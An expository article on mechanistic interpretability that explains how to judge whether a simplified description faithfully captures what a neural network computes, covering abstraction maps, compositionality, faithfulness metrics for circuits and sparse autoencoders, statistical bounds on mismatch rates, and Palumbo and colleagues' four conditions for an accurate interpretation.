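# Approximate semantics of neural networks: when a simplified description faithfully captures what a network computes

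## Networks as programs and descriptions as simpler programs

An approximate semantics of a neural network is a simplified account of what the network computes, together with a measure of how far the account departs from the network. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, often billions, which training gradually changes until the outputs are close to the ones its designers want. Anyone who has the constants can run the network and write out every multiplication and addition without knowing what procedure the arithmetic carries out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks, try to describe that procedure as a short program in terms a person can follow. Such a program almost never agrees with the network on every input and at every step, so its usefulness depends on how large the disagreements are and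 where they occur.

### A network and its components

Networks suit this treatment because they are already a simple kind of program. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, treat a network as a program in a purely functional language, where every operation turns an input into an output and has no other effect. The basic operations are the network's layers, and the network is their composition, with each layer taking the previous layer's output as its input.

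The numbers that pass between the operations are the network's activations. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, consists mainly of two kinds of operation. Attention adds information from other positions in the text to the activations at each position, with weights that depend on the text. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the activations at each position separately, through a linear map, a simple nonlinear function and a second linear map. The network finally produces logits, one score for each possible output, and its answer is usually the output with the highest score.

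The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is small enough to follow by hand. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a common nonlinear function that returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. On the input −3, the network forms the pair (−3, 3), applies ReLU to each number to get (0, 3), and adds to get 3. On the input 2, it forms (2, −2), then (2, 0), then 2. After ReLU, at least one member of the pair is always zero and the other is the input without its sign, so "absolute value" is a good short description of the network.

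The syntax of this network is its components and the wiring between them. Its semantics is the function it computes from inputs to outputs. Many different syntaxes can have the same semantics. For example, max(x, −x) and √(x²) also compute the absolute value, though neither formula contains a ReLU. Rewiring the same parts can also change the semantics. If the network applied ReLU before negating, it would compute ReLU(x) + (−ReLU(x)), which is zero for every input.

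To compare a network with a description piece by piece, an analyst has to choose where to cut. Palumbo and colleagues define a decomposition as a list of programs whose composition is the original program again. One decomposition of the absolute-value network follows its layers and has two components:

1. *Rectify*: turn x into the pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)).
2. *Add*: turn the pair (p, q) into p + q.

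Another decomposition follows its branches and has three:

1. Compute ReLU(x), and keep x for later.
2. Compute ReLU(−x).
3. Add the two results.

The network's branches run in parallel, but a decomposition is a sequence of steps. Palumbo and colleagues give a general method for converting such networks into a sequence. It orders the operations so that each comes after those it depends on, and passes every value computed so far to the next step.

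Both decompositions give the same output on every input, but their intermediate values differ. On the input −3, the layer version holds the pair (0, 3) after its first component, while the branch version holds the original −3 and a zero. The choice of decomposition therefore limits which descriptions an analyst can check step by step. "Find the positive part, find the negative part, add them" matches the branch version exactly but has one more step than the layer version. In large networks, analysts usually divide the computation by layer because the code already defines the layers. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that nothing guarantees that those boundaries coincide with intelligible units of computation.

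### Right outputs without an explanation

Suppose the absolute-value network only receives whole numbers from −4 to 4. A lookup table with nine rows, mapping −4 to 4, −3 to 3, and so on, then reproduces its outputs perfectly. But the table doesn't show how the network gets from −3 to 3, or what the entries have in common. It also has no row for 5, an input for which the description "absolute value" correctly gives the network's output, 5.

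Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, make the same point about large models. They argue that a record of which inputs lead to which outputs is not enough to establish the mechanism in between. One of their examples is a set of psychological tests in which a child must recognise that someone else holds a false belief. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3, an early large language model, did about as well on these tests as nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman then made minor changes to the stories that still required reasoning about a false belief, and performance fell sharply. The original scores were consistent both with a model that tracks beliefs and with one that had picked up patterns from published versions of the tests.

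More detail does not by itself make a description useful. A language model could in principle be written out as one enormous composite function. This formula would be exact and complete, but Millière and Buckner regard it as useless for explaining the model's behaviour in a given context. Unlike the lookup table, it includes every step of the computation, but it simplifies none of them. A description can also be too general. An analyst could label every component "a mathematical function", an interpretation that Gauderis and colleagues class as valid but trivial.

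They also separate two standards that a description can meet, following earlier work by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi. A description has behavioural faithfulness if its outputs match the network's outputs. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's intermediate activations as well. The formula √(x²) gives the same output as the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for every real number, so it would pass any test of outputs. But the formula squares the input before taking the root, and the network has no squaring step. An analyst who believed it did would look for that step inside the network, and might expect to change the output by tampering with it.

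### Translating between activations and symbols

Checking intermediate steps is difficult because the network's intermediate values are vectors of real numbers, while the description's are things like "negative" or "the clause *a or b*". Palumbo and colleagues treat the description as a program in a second language, divided into as many components as the network, and add functions that translate between the two kinds of values. They concentrate on whether a given program is a valid description of a given network. They do not try to define which programs a human can understand, because they consider that judgment subjective and dependent on the subject matter.

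For the absolute-value network decomposed by layer, a description might have two components. The first separates the number into a sign and a size, so that −3 becomes "negative, 3". The second drops the sign and returns the size.

An abstraction map α maps activations to the description's symbols. After the first component, the activations are a pair (p, q), which a suitable α maps to "negative, q" if q is greater than zero and to "non-negative, p" otherwise. The table shows how the network and α process three inputs.

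| Input | Activations after *rectify* | α of those activations | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | (0, 3) | negative, 3 | 3 |
| 0 | (0, 0) | non-negative, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | non-negative, 2 | 2 |

The description's first component also produces the third column from the input, so the description is accurate for the middle of the computation as well as the end.

A concretisation map γ goes the other way, from symbols to activations that the network can process. Here γ sends "negative, 3" to (0, 3) and "non-negative, 2" to (2, 0). An analyst can then replace the network's first component with the description's first component, use γ to translate its output into a pair, and run the rest of the network on that pair. If the network's final outputs stay the same, the description's component can stand in for the real one.

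In a large network, neither map is so easy to write down. Palumbo and colleagues liken α to a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property of the input from the activations, and they stress that each new description needs its own α and γ. The maps can also perform computation that the description attributes to the network. Suppose α sends (p, q) to (p + q)² in a test of the false description that squares and then takes the root. The result is x², which is what the squaring step produces, so the description appears to match the network's activations even though α did all the squaring. A test of a description therefore means little without a limit on how complicated the maps can be.

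The last ingredient is an input distribution, which specifies what inputs occur and how often. Agreement is always over some range of inputs, and real networks have far more conceivable inputs than an analyst can try. The distribution also determines which activations occur inside the network. In the example, the *rectify* step never produces a pair with two positive members, so adding the two members gives the same result as taking the larger one on every pair that occurs. "Take the larger" would therefore pass as a description of the second component. The two operations differ on the pair (1, 2), which no input to this network produces, because adding gives 3 and taking the larger gives 2.

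### Where "approximate semantics" comes from

The idea of replacing a program's semantics with a simpler approximation comes from program analysis, which tries to establish facts about programs without running them on every input. Patrick and Radhia Cousot gave the idea a general theory in 1977, under the name abstract interpretation. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation* defines it as a theory for approximating the semantics of systems such as running programs. Their motive was that no algorithm can compute the full semantics of an arbitrary program. Cousot (2000) summarises the remedy as designing an approximation of the semantics by hand and checking the program's specification against it.

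We can analyze the absolute-value network using only the signs of its values. A negative input becomes the pair (negative, positive), ReLU turns that into (zero, positive), and the sum is positive. By the same reasoning, a positive input gives a positive sum, and zero gives zero. These three calculations cover infinitely many inputs and show that the output is never negative. In this analysis, α maps a number to its sign, and γ maps a sign to the set of all numbers that have it.

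Palumbo and colleagues brought the approach to interpretability in a paper that first appeared in July 2024. They took α and γ from the Cousots, and they characterise an interpretation as a program that approximately captures a network's semantics. They follow the Cousots loosely in places. Running a network already computes its function, so the purpose of the approximation is to produce a program that people can read. Their γ returns a single activation, rather than a whole set as in the sign analysis, because the remaining layers need an actual vector to work on. They also require agreement only with high probability, while the Cousots' theory requires approximations that hold for every input.

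### Compositionality and substitution

This helps much only if knowing the parts adds up to knowing the whole. The principle that it does is called compositionality, and philosophers and linguists worked it out for sentences long before anyone applied it to networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) formulates it as the claim that an expression's structure and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole.

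The principle of compositionality has to mention structure because the parts alone don't determine the meaning of the whole. Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality I*, describe a medieval theory on which the meaning of a sentence is the sum of the meanings of its words. They point out that "All A's are B's" and "All B's are A's" would then mean the same thing. The network that negates after ReLU instead of before it, and so returns zero on every input, is a similar counterexample.

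Richard Montague, a logician, put the principle into algebra in 1970. Let F be a rule of syntax that builds an expression out of parts e₁, …, e_k, and let m assign meanings to expressions. The assignment is compositional if for every such F there is an operation G on meanings with

m(F(e₁, …, e_k)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(e_k)).

For networks, F places one component after another, and G composes the functions they compute. For example, *rectify* followed by *add* computes the function of *rectify* and then applies the function of *add* to the output. When meanings are exact functions, every network satisfies the equation automatically.

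Gottlob Frege gave an older form of the principle in 1892. He held that replacing a word in a sentence with another word that has the same reference cannot change the reference of the sentence, which for him was its truth or falsity. "Cicero conquered Gaul" is false, and Tully is another name for Cicero, so "Tully conquered Gaul" is false too. Pagin and Westerståhl mention that some historians doubt that Frege believed in compositionality as a general principle. They also show that Frege's substitution form is equivalent to the algebraic form, provided that the parts of a meaningful expression always have meanings themselves.

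By the substitution principle, replacing a component of a network with another that computes the same function leaves the function of the whole network unchanged. For example, (|x| − x)/2 equals ReLU(−x) for every x, so it can replace the second branch without changing the output. This principle would justify understanding a network one component at a time.

Pagin and Westerståhl emphasise that compositionality is a relation between a syntax and a choice of meanings. It holds trivially if every expression has the same meaning, as when an analyst labels every component "a mathematical function". It fails for some other choices. If two components count as equal in meaning whenever they agree on the activations of one particular network, then "add" and "take the larger" are synonyms in the absolute-value network, but exchanging them in a different network can change its output.

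The second caution is that the principle covers only replacements with exactly the same meaning, which descriptions rarely have. For example, a faulty ReLU might be correct except that it never returns more than 3. If the inputs are spread evenly over the whole numbers from −4 to 4, using it in the first branch makes the output wrong only at 4, and using it in the second branch makes the output wrong only at −4. Each replacement alone makes the network wrong on one input in nine, and both together make it wrong on two in nine.

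When replacements are only approximately equal, three questions arise. The first is how to measure the error. The faulty network is wrong on 22 per cent of its inputs but never off by more than 1, and either figure could matter more depending on the use. The second is how much error a description can have before it no longer supports the claims people want to make with it. The third is what conditions a description's components must meet, beyond producing the right outputs, since the procedure that squares and takes the root has no output error but is still a false account of the network.

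## How far a description's outputs may differ from the network's

A language model's output is a list of probabilities, one for each word or word fragment that could come next. Some descriptions predict only the most likely next word, while others are cut-down versions of the network that produce a full list of probabilities. Researchers use several measures to compare a description's output with the network's, and the choice of measure can change which of two descriptions is closer.

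### Measures of the difference

The simplest measure is the mismatch rate. For a network t, a description h and a distribution D of inputs x, it is

ε = Pr_{x∼D}[h(x) ≠ t(x)].

Two lists of real numbers almost never agree exactly, so Palumbo and colleagues first reduce the network's logits to the top answer or the top few. The mismatch rate suits descriptions that are ordinary programs, because they return an answer without a probability. But it counts every wrong answer equally, so if the network's answer is 6, a description that returns 7 does as badly as one that returns 600. The rate also doesn't depend on how strongly the network preferred its answer.

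Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full lists. If the network gives answer y the probability p(y) and the description gives it q(y), then

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)).

The divergence is zero when the lists are identical. It is large when the description gives very little probability to an answer to which the network gives high probability, and infinite when the description gives such an answer no probability. It is therefore poorly suited to a program that outputs only one answer.

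Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". Suppose a network and two descriptions give these probabilities for the next word:

| | Mary | John | Anything else | Top answer | KL divergence from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Mary | 0 |
| Description A | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.05 | John | 0.002 |
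| Description B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Mary | 0.69 |

Description B is better when judged by top answer, so someone who wants to know which name the network ranks first should use it. Description A is better when judged by KL divergence, which matters when a language model picks its words at random according to these probabilities, as language models often do. This network would then write "John" 45 per cent of the time. A predicts that almost exactly, while B predicts 5 per cent.

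KL divergence also becomes hard to interpret when a network is nearly certain of its answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) examines whether models' written reasoning determines their answers. In its experiments, after reinforcement learning made a model's answers almost deterministic, a KL-based score depended strongly on how much uncertainty remained, but not in a consistent direction. This suggests that large values can partly reflect the instability of comparing two sharply peaked distributions.

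Squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers, Σ_i (u_i − v_i)². Researchers mostly apply it to activations, though it works on logits too. It ignores how the differences affect the network's output. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because only the gaps between logits matter, yet with a vocabulary of 50,000 the squared distance is five million. A small distance can also come with a large change in output. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that computed an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which its activations varied most, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions.

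Share of loss recovered is a common score for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features and then reconstruct the originals. To test one, researchers substitute the reconstruction for the real activations and see how much worse the network becomes at predicting text. The loss, L, is the average of −ln(probability given to the word that actually came next). *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the share recovered as

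1 − (L_reconstructed − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original),

where L_zero is the loss after setting the activations to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100 per cent, and an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0.

The score depends heavily on that baseline. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.2, and the loss with the activations set to zero is 12. The autoencoder recovers 97.8 per cent of the loss. If the baseline is the average activation instead of zero, and its loss is 5, the same autoencoder recovers 90 per cent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, therefore warns against comparing scores that use different baselines.

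*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) shows how the zero baseline can make a reconstruction look better than it is. Against this baseline, an autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's loss. Yet with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

The loss also compares predictions with the text rather than with the network's original predictions, so it can stay the same when a reconstruction improves some predictions and worsens others. When almost all of the loss is recovered, it is also a poor measure of the features themselves. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two autoencoders recovered 99.5 per cent of the loss but scored 0.902 and 0.729 on a test of whether specific features had absorbed cases that belonged to more general ones. For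 this reason, *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for autoencoders, treats a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as "necessary but not sufficient".

The last measure is the worst-case difference, the largest value that any of these differences takes over all inputs. It reflects a single bad failure that an average would dilute, but it doesn't show how often that failure happens. It is also the hardest to obtain, because the largest difference in a sample is only a lower bound on the largest difference over all inputs, and an upper bound requires a proof that covers every input.

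### Scoring circuits

Many of the descriptions that researchers score this way are circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that supposedly perform some task by themselves. To run a circuit alone, researchers replace the signals from the rest of the network, which is called ablation. The replacements can be zeros, average activations, or activations from a different input (resampling). A circuit's faithfulness is how closely its outputs under ablation match the full network's.

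The best-known circuit comes from Kevin Wang and colleagues, who looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. They scored the circuit by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, which was 87 per cent of the full network's.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recalculated the circuit's faithfulness score with small changes to the method. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially, in one version to a median well above 100 per cent. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. The score also depended on the order in which a sentence named the two people.

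The circuit's score depended even on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated the percentage that the circuit recovered. When Miller and colleagues calculated the percentage for each prompt and then averaged, the result was much higher. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. The averages are 2.05 and 1.75, so the circuit recovers 85 per cent. But the separate percentages are 75 and 500, which average 288. Prompts on which the network's logit difference between the two names is close to zero can dominate the average of the percentages.

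Researchers have since tried to standardise these scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the full network, ∅ is the network with everything ablated, and m is usually the logit difference. They argue that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two separate goals, and they give each its own measure. The circuit performance ratio is the average of f over circuits of many sizes, so it rewards components that help with the task. The circuit-model distance is the average of |1 − f|, so it rewards circuits that behave like the network, including where the network does badly.

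A circuit with f = 2 favors the right answer twice as strongly as the network does. It scores very well on the first measure, the performance ratio, but no better than an empty circuit on the second, distance, because |1 − 2| = |1 − 0|. Distance is clearly the right measure for judging a description. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used both. One team had the best performance ratios, including an average of 2.43 for GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, while another did especially well on distance.

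*MechRL* (2026), which trains a program to search for circuits, normalises KL divergence in a similar way. It scores each circuit by 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with every connection cut. Like loss recovered, this score depends on how badly the network performs at this baseline.

The disagreement between A and B in the table also occurs in real circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran four automatic circuit-finding methods on four language-model tasks. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits by KL divergence on 100 prompts and by answer agreement on 100 others. The circuit with the lower KL divergence had the lower answer agreement in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method.

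Geng and colleagues treat these cases as failures of KL divergence because they define the better circuit as the one with more matching answers. Someone who cared about probabilities could treat them as failures of answer matching instead. Most of the reversals are also small. The average loss was under two percentage points for every method, and some reversals of that size would come from using different prompts for the two measures.

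The choice of ablation had far larger effects. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping components in and out of a known one. On a task where the answer must be a later year than the one in the prompt, KL divergence misranked 4.4 per cent of pairs of circuits under resample ablation and 53.4 per cent under zero ablation. Under zero ablation, the circuit it wrongly ranked higher matched 26 percentage points fewer answers on average than the other in the pair. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the measure and the ablation used.

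### Averages depend on the inputs

All of these measures except the worst case are averages over a distribution of inputs, so changing the distribution can change the score even if the network and description stay the same. For example, the absolute-value network with the faulty ReLU in its first branch is wrong only at 4. Its mismatch rate of 1 in 9 falls to zero if 4 never occurs, and rises to one half if 4 occurs half the time.

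A description can also have a low average mismatch rate and still be nearly useless on one group of inputs. Suppose 2 per cent of prompts in the Mary-and-John task involve a romantic gift. A description that is wrong on half of those and on one in a thousand of the rest has an overall mismatch rate of 1.1 per cent.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits on a million pairs of prompts, where the second prompt in each pair supplied the replacement activations. For Wang and colleagues' circuit, the KL divergence between the network's output and the circuit's averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. Many of the worst prompts had someone giving a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the network outside the circuit become active only in such romantic contexts, though they didn't isolate those parts.

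They combined prompts more freely than the original circuit studies had, which may account for some of the high average. But Miller and colleagues found the same unevenness with the original method. The share of the logit difference that the circuit recovered varied widely between prompts, and scores far above and far below 100 per cent partly cancelled out in the average. They concluded that the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

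The circuit for later years did better. Its KL divergence from the network averaged 2.09 and reached at most 5.31, and even in the ten worst cases its top answer matched the network's. The probabilities in those cases were far apart because the prompt contained a late year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, while the replacement activations came from a prompt with an early year such as 01, which allows almost any.

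Kinds of input missing from the test set are a harder problem. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types. They then simplified the vectors that determine where the network's attention goes, for instance by keeping only a few dimensions. With four dimensions, the simplified network matched almost 100 per cent of the original's predictions on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it.

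Another simplification had the opposite problem. Friedman and colleagues made the network put all its attention on the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it out. This version matched the original well on brackets nested no more deeply than in training, but it did slightly better on deeper nesting. An analyst who relied on it would have overestimated the network's performance there. Scores on familiar inputs would not have revealed either problem.

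If no input is more than c times as common in the new distribution as in the old one, the mismatch rate can rise by a factor of at most c. For example, if the rate is 0.001 in testing and no input becomes more than ten times as common, the rate in use can be at most 0.01. If the new distribution includes inputs that had no chance of appearing in the test, like Friedman and colleagues' new arrangements, no such c exists and the test rate doesn't limit the rate in use.

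### What a test set can establish

A test samples only some of the inputs in the distribution, so it can only estimate the true mismatch rate. Palumbo and colleagues therefore report every ε as the upper bound of a one-sided 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. If a test finds k mismatches in n inputs, the bound is the true rate at which the chance of finding k or fewer would be exactly 5 per cent. At any higher rate, that chance would be smaller.

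When a test finds no mismatches, the calculation is short. At a true rate of ε, the chance of n matches in a row is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Palumbo and colleagues tested one part of their description of a logic-solving network on 80,000 formulas and found no mismatches, so they report an ε of 0.0000374. For another network, which adds numbers modulo 113, they report 0.000335, which also corresponds to a perfect record. The second figure is nine times the first only because the test was smaller, at roughly 8,900 inputs. That network has just 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so running all of them would have given the exact rate with no need for a bound.

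A reported ε can thus be the smallest mismatch rate that the test set could establish. Many tests in the field use far fewer examples than these. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, uses 256 evaluation examples by default in its published studies. The table gives the upper bound on the mismatch rate that several test sets could establish with 95 per cent confidence if no mismatches were found.

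| Test set | Inputs | Lowest ε it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, Arad and colleagues | 50 | 5.8% |
| One task, Geng and colleagues | 100 | 3.0% |
| Default evaluation, *CircuitKIT* | 256 | 1.2% |
| Mary-and-John task, Arad and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| Logic formulas, Palumbo and colleagues | 80,000 | 0.0037% |

In a small test, a single mismatch raises the bound considerably. With 100 inputs, the bound is 3.0 per cent if there are no mismatches and 4.7 per cent if there is one. In a large test, the bound is close to the observed rate. If 800 of 80,000 inputs are mismatches, the observed rate is 1 per cent and the bound is about 1.06 per cent.

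The calculation assumes that the analyst drew the inputs independently and didn't use them to build the description. Reusing inputs in different combinations provides less evidence than drawing the same number of independent samples. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso made their million pairs from 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts. They note that the pairs are not independent and, to be cautious, treat them as 1,000 samples.

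The Clopper-Pearson method also works only for yes-or-no results. KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few extreme inputs missing from the sample could change its average considerably. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso bound its percentiles instead. To bound the 99th percentile, they use the sample's 99.5th percentile. With 1,049 independent samples, this value has a 95 per cent chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. The worst 1 per cent of inputs remain unbounded.

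### How small ε has to be

Whether an error is acceptable depends on what the description is for. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, make this point about simplified causal models. In one of their examples, a laboratory with a detailed model of smoking and lung cancer wants to use another laboratory's simpler one. If it needs only a health index, it should check that the two models give the same index. If it needs the detailed variables for further calculations, it should also measure how much information it loses by going through the simpler model.

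#### Predicting typical behaviour

For predicting what a network will usually do, ε = 0.01 is often good enough. On inputs from the same distribution, the description gives the network's answer 99 times in 100. But a useful description also has to do much better than the best constant answer. If a spam filter flags one email in a hundred, the description "it never flags anything" has an ε of 0.01. Zennaro and colleagues give a more extreme example, a causal model with only one possible state. Its error on their consistency measure is zero, compared with 0.385 for a simplification that keeps smoking and health, yet it contains no information. Half of the formulas that Palumbo and colleagues used have a solution, so a constant answer would be wrong about half the time, and an ε of 0.01 would be a much better result than it is for the spam filter.

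#### Explaining the network's mistakes

A network's mistakes are usually a small share of its outputs, so a description can fail to predict any of them and still have a low ε. Palumbo and colleagues' logic network is right on 99.76 per cent of test formulas. A program that solved every formula correctly would disagree with the network only on the other 0.24 per cent, so it would have an ε of 0.0024 while predicting none of the network's mistakes. The better of Palumbo and colleagues' two descriptions has an ε of 0.0029 for its final output, so its overall agreement with the network can't show that it explains any of the mistakes.

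More generally, suppose some behaviour occurs on a fraction r of inputs. Even if every mismatch falls on those inputs, the description still agrees with the network on at least

1 − ε/r

of them. For the logic network's mistakes, r is 0.0024. An ε of 0.0005 would guarantee that a description reproduces at least 79 per cent of them. The analyst can also measure this directly, by collecting the network's mistakes and checking how many the description makes too.

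#### Ruling out a rare failure

Suppose a network does something dangerous on one input in a thousand, and a description with ε = 0.01 implies that it never does. In a million inputs, the dangerous behaviour occurs 1,000 times, while the description may be wrong 10,000 times, so it could miss every instance and stay within its error limit. The formula gives 1 − 0.01/0.001 = −9, which is no guarantee. An ε of 0.01 is therefore too large to show whether a behaviour with a frequency of 0.001 exists.

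To guarantee that the description catches 90 per cent of these cases, ε must be at most 0.0001, which requires about 30,000 test inputs without a mismatch. For a failure that occurs once in a million inputs, the same guarantee requires about 30 million. If the analyst already knows which inputs are risky, testing only those takes far fewer tests, since 300 without a mismatch are enough to bound the mismatch rate within that group below 1 per cent. But people often don't know what triggers the failures they most want to rule out.

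Comparing a description's outputs with the network's on random inputs is no better than testing the network alone for showing that dangerous behaviour is rare. If nobody sees the behaviour in 30,000 runs of the network, the same calculation puts its frequency below 0.0001. A description could improve on this only by supporting conclusions about inputs that nobody has tried. Friedman and colleagues' bracket networks show that agreement on familiar inputs is a poor basis for such conclusions, so the case for trusting a description on untried inputs depends on whether its steps match what the network's components do.

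## Four conditions linking a description to a network's components

A description can match a network's outputs without capturing how the network computes them, because different procedures can compute the same function. For example, Quicksort and Mergesort both sort a list, but Quicksort repeatedly splits the list into smaller and larger elements, while Mergesort sorts the two halves separately and then merges them. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, call such procedures extensionally equivalent, because their outputs are the same, but not intensionally equivalent, because they work differently. Palumbo and colleagues therefore set four conditions that a description must meet at every component.

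### One function, several procedures

Scheurer and colleagues give an example in which a program takes two positive numbers and checks whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁, while its description is "x₀ > x₁". The two agree on every pair of positive numbers, so testing them on such pairs doesn't reveal that their procedures differ. On the inputs −1 and 2, however, the reciprocals are −1 and 0.5, so the program returns true while the description returns false.

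Trained networks can differ in the same way. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues described two circuits for modular addition, which is addition that wraps round as on a clock face. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives the formulas. Both circuits place a number a on a circle, at the point

(cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n)),

where n is the number at which the addition wraps round and f is a whole number called the frequency. The "clock" circuit adds the angles of the two inputs, which requires multiplying their coordinates. The "pizza" circuit adds the two points as vectors, which needs no multiplication.

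When n = 12 and f = 1, the clock circuit represents both 2 + 4 and 1 + 5 by the point (−1, 0), while the pizza circuit represents 2 + 4 by (0, 1.73) and 1 + 5 by (0, 1). Later steps can turn either kind of value into the right answer, but the clock procedure does not correctly describe a pizza network's intermediate values.

Whether clock and pizza networks count as using different procedures depends on how detailed the description is. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. That description could be true of both networks, but one that includes what they do after placing the inputs on a circle could be true of only one.

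Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compared procedures on a larger scale. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare the result with 1, 2, …, 10 or its reverse. The other two look for duplicates, since ten numbers from 1 to 10 with no duplicates must include every number in that range. They built each procedure into a transformer and made 100 variants of it with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so any two could disagree on at most 8 per cent of the test lists.

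They then checked whether they could identify the procedure from the activations. Their score depends on how often a network's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of another network, where "closer" means that a linear map converts one set into the other more accurately. The score is 1 if this happens half the time, meaning the activations don't distinguish the two networks, and 0 if it always happens. Networks with the same procedure scored high. The average was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding. The activations therefore distinguished procedures that were barely distinguishable from the outputs, although these networks were built to follow known procedures and have much cleaner internals than most trained networks.

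### The definition

Palumbo and colleagues presented their definition at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. It starts with a network t and a description h, each divided into n components. The network's i-th component is t[i], and its prefix of length i, t[1..i], is the first i components run in order. The description's h[i] and h[1..i] are defined the same way.

The maps α_i and γ_i translate between the activations after component i and the description's symbols, while α₀ translates the raw input, for example from a code number to the word it stands for. Because the conditions require exact equality, the description's values must be discrete. Each condition must hold for every i from 1 to n, with inputs x drawn from a distribution D.

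Prefix equivalence requires the description to reach the right intermediate value when it starts from the input:

Pr[α_i(t[1..i](x)) = h[1..i](α₀(x))] ≥ 1 − ε.

The left side runs the network for i components and translates the activations into symbols. The right side translates the input and runs the description for i steps.

Component equivalence tests a single step:

Pr[α_i(t[1..i](x)) = h[i](α_{i−1}(t[1..i−1](x)))] ≥ 1 − ε.

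The description's i-th component now starts from the network's own activations, translated into symbols, so mistakes in the description's earlier steps can't affect the result.

Prefix replaceability compares final outputs instead of intermediate values:

Pr[t(x) = t[i+1..n](γ_i(h[1..i](α₀(x))))] ≥ 1 − ε.

The description carries out the first i steps, γ_i turns its result into activations, and the remaining components of the network finish the computation. The output should be the same as if the network had carried out every step.

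Component replaceability swaps out one component and leaves the rest of the network in place:

Pr[t(x) = t[i+1..n](γ_i(h[i](α_{i−1}(t[1..i−1](x)))))] ≥ 1 − ε.

The network runs up to component i, the description's version of that component replaces it for one step, and the network then runs to the end.

A description that meets all four conditions is an ε-accurate interpretation of the network for that decomposition and that distribution. A decomposition into n components gives 4n mismatch rates, and ε must be at least as large as the largest of them. Every mismatch is measured against the network's own values, so an analyst doesn't need to know the correct answers to the task.

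Palumbo and colleagues sum up the four conditions as "invariance to interleaving". If the network is drawn as a row of steps and the description as a second row beneath it, α leads down and γ leads up. Under each condition, two routes through this diagram should almost always end at the same value.

The equivalence conditions test whether the description's values can be computed from the activations using α. The replaceability conditions test whether the network still works with the activations that γ produces. In the prefix conditions, the description's earlier errors carry forward and can accumulate over many steps, even if each component is nearly right. The component conditions show which step an error comes from.

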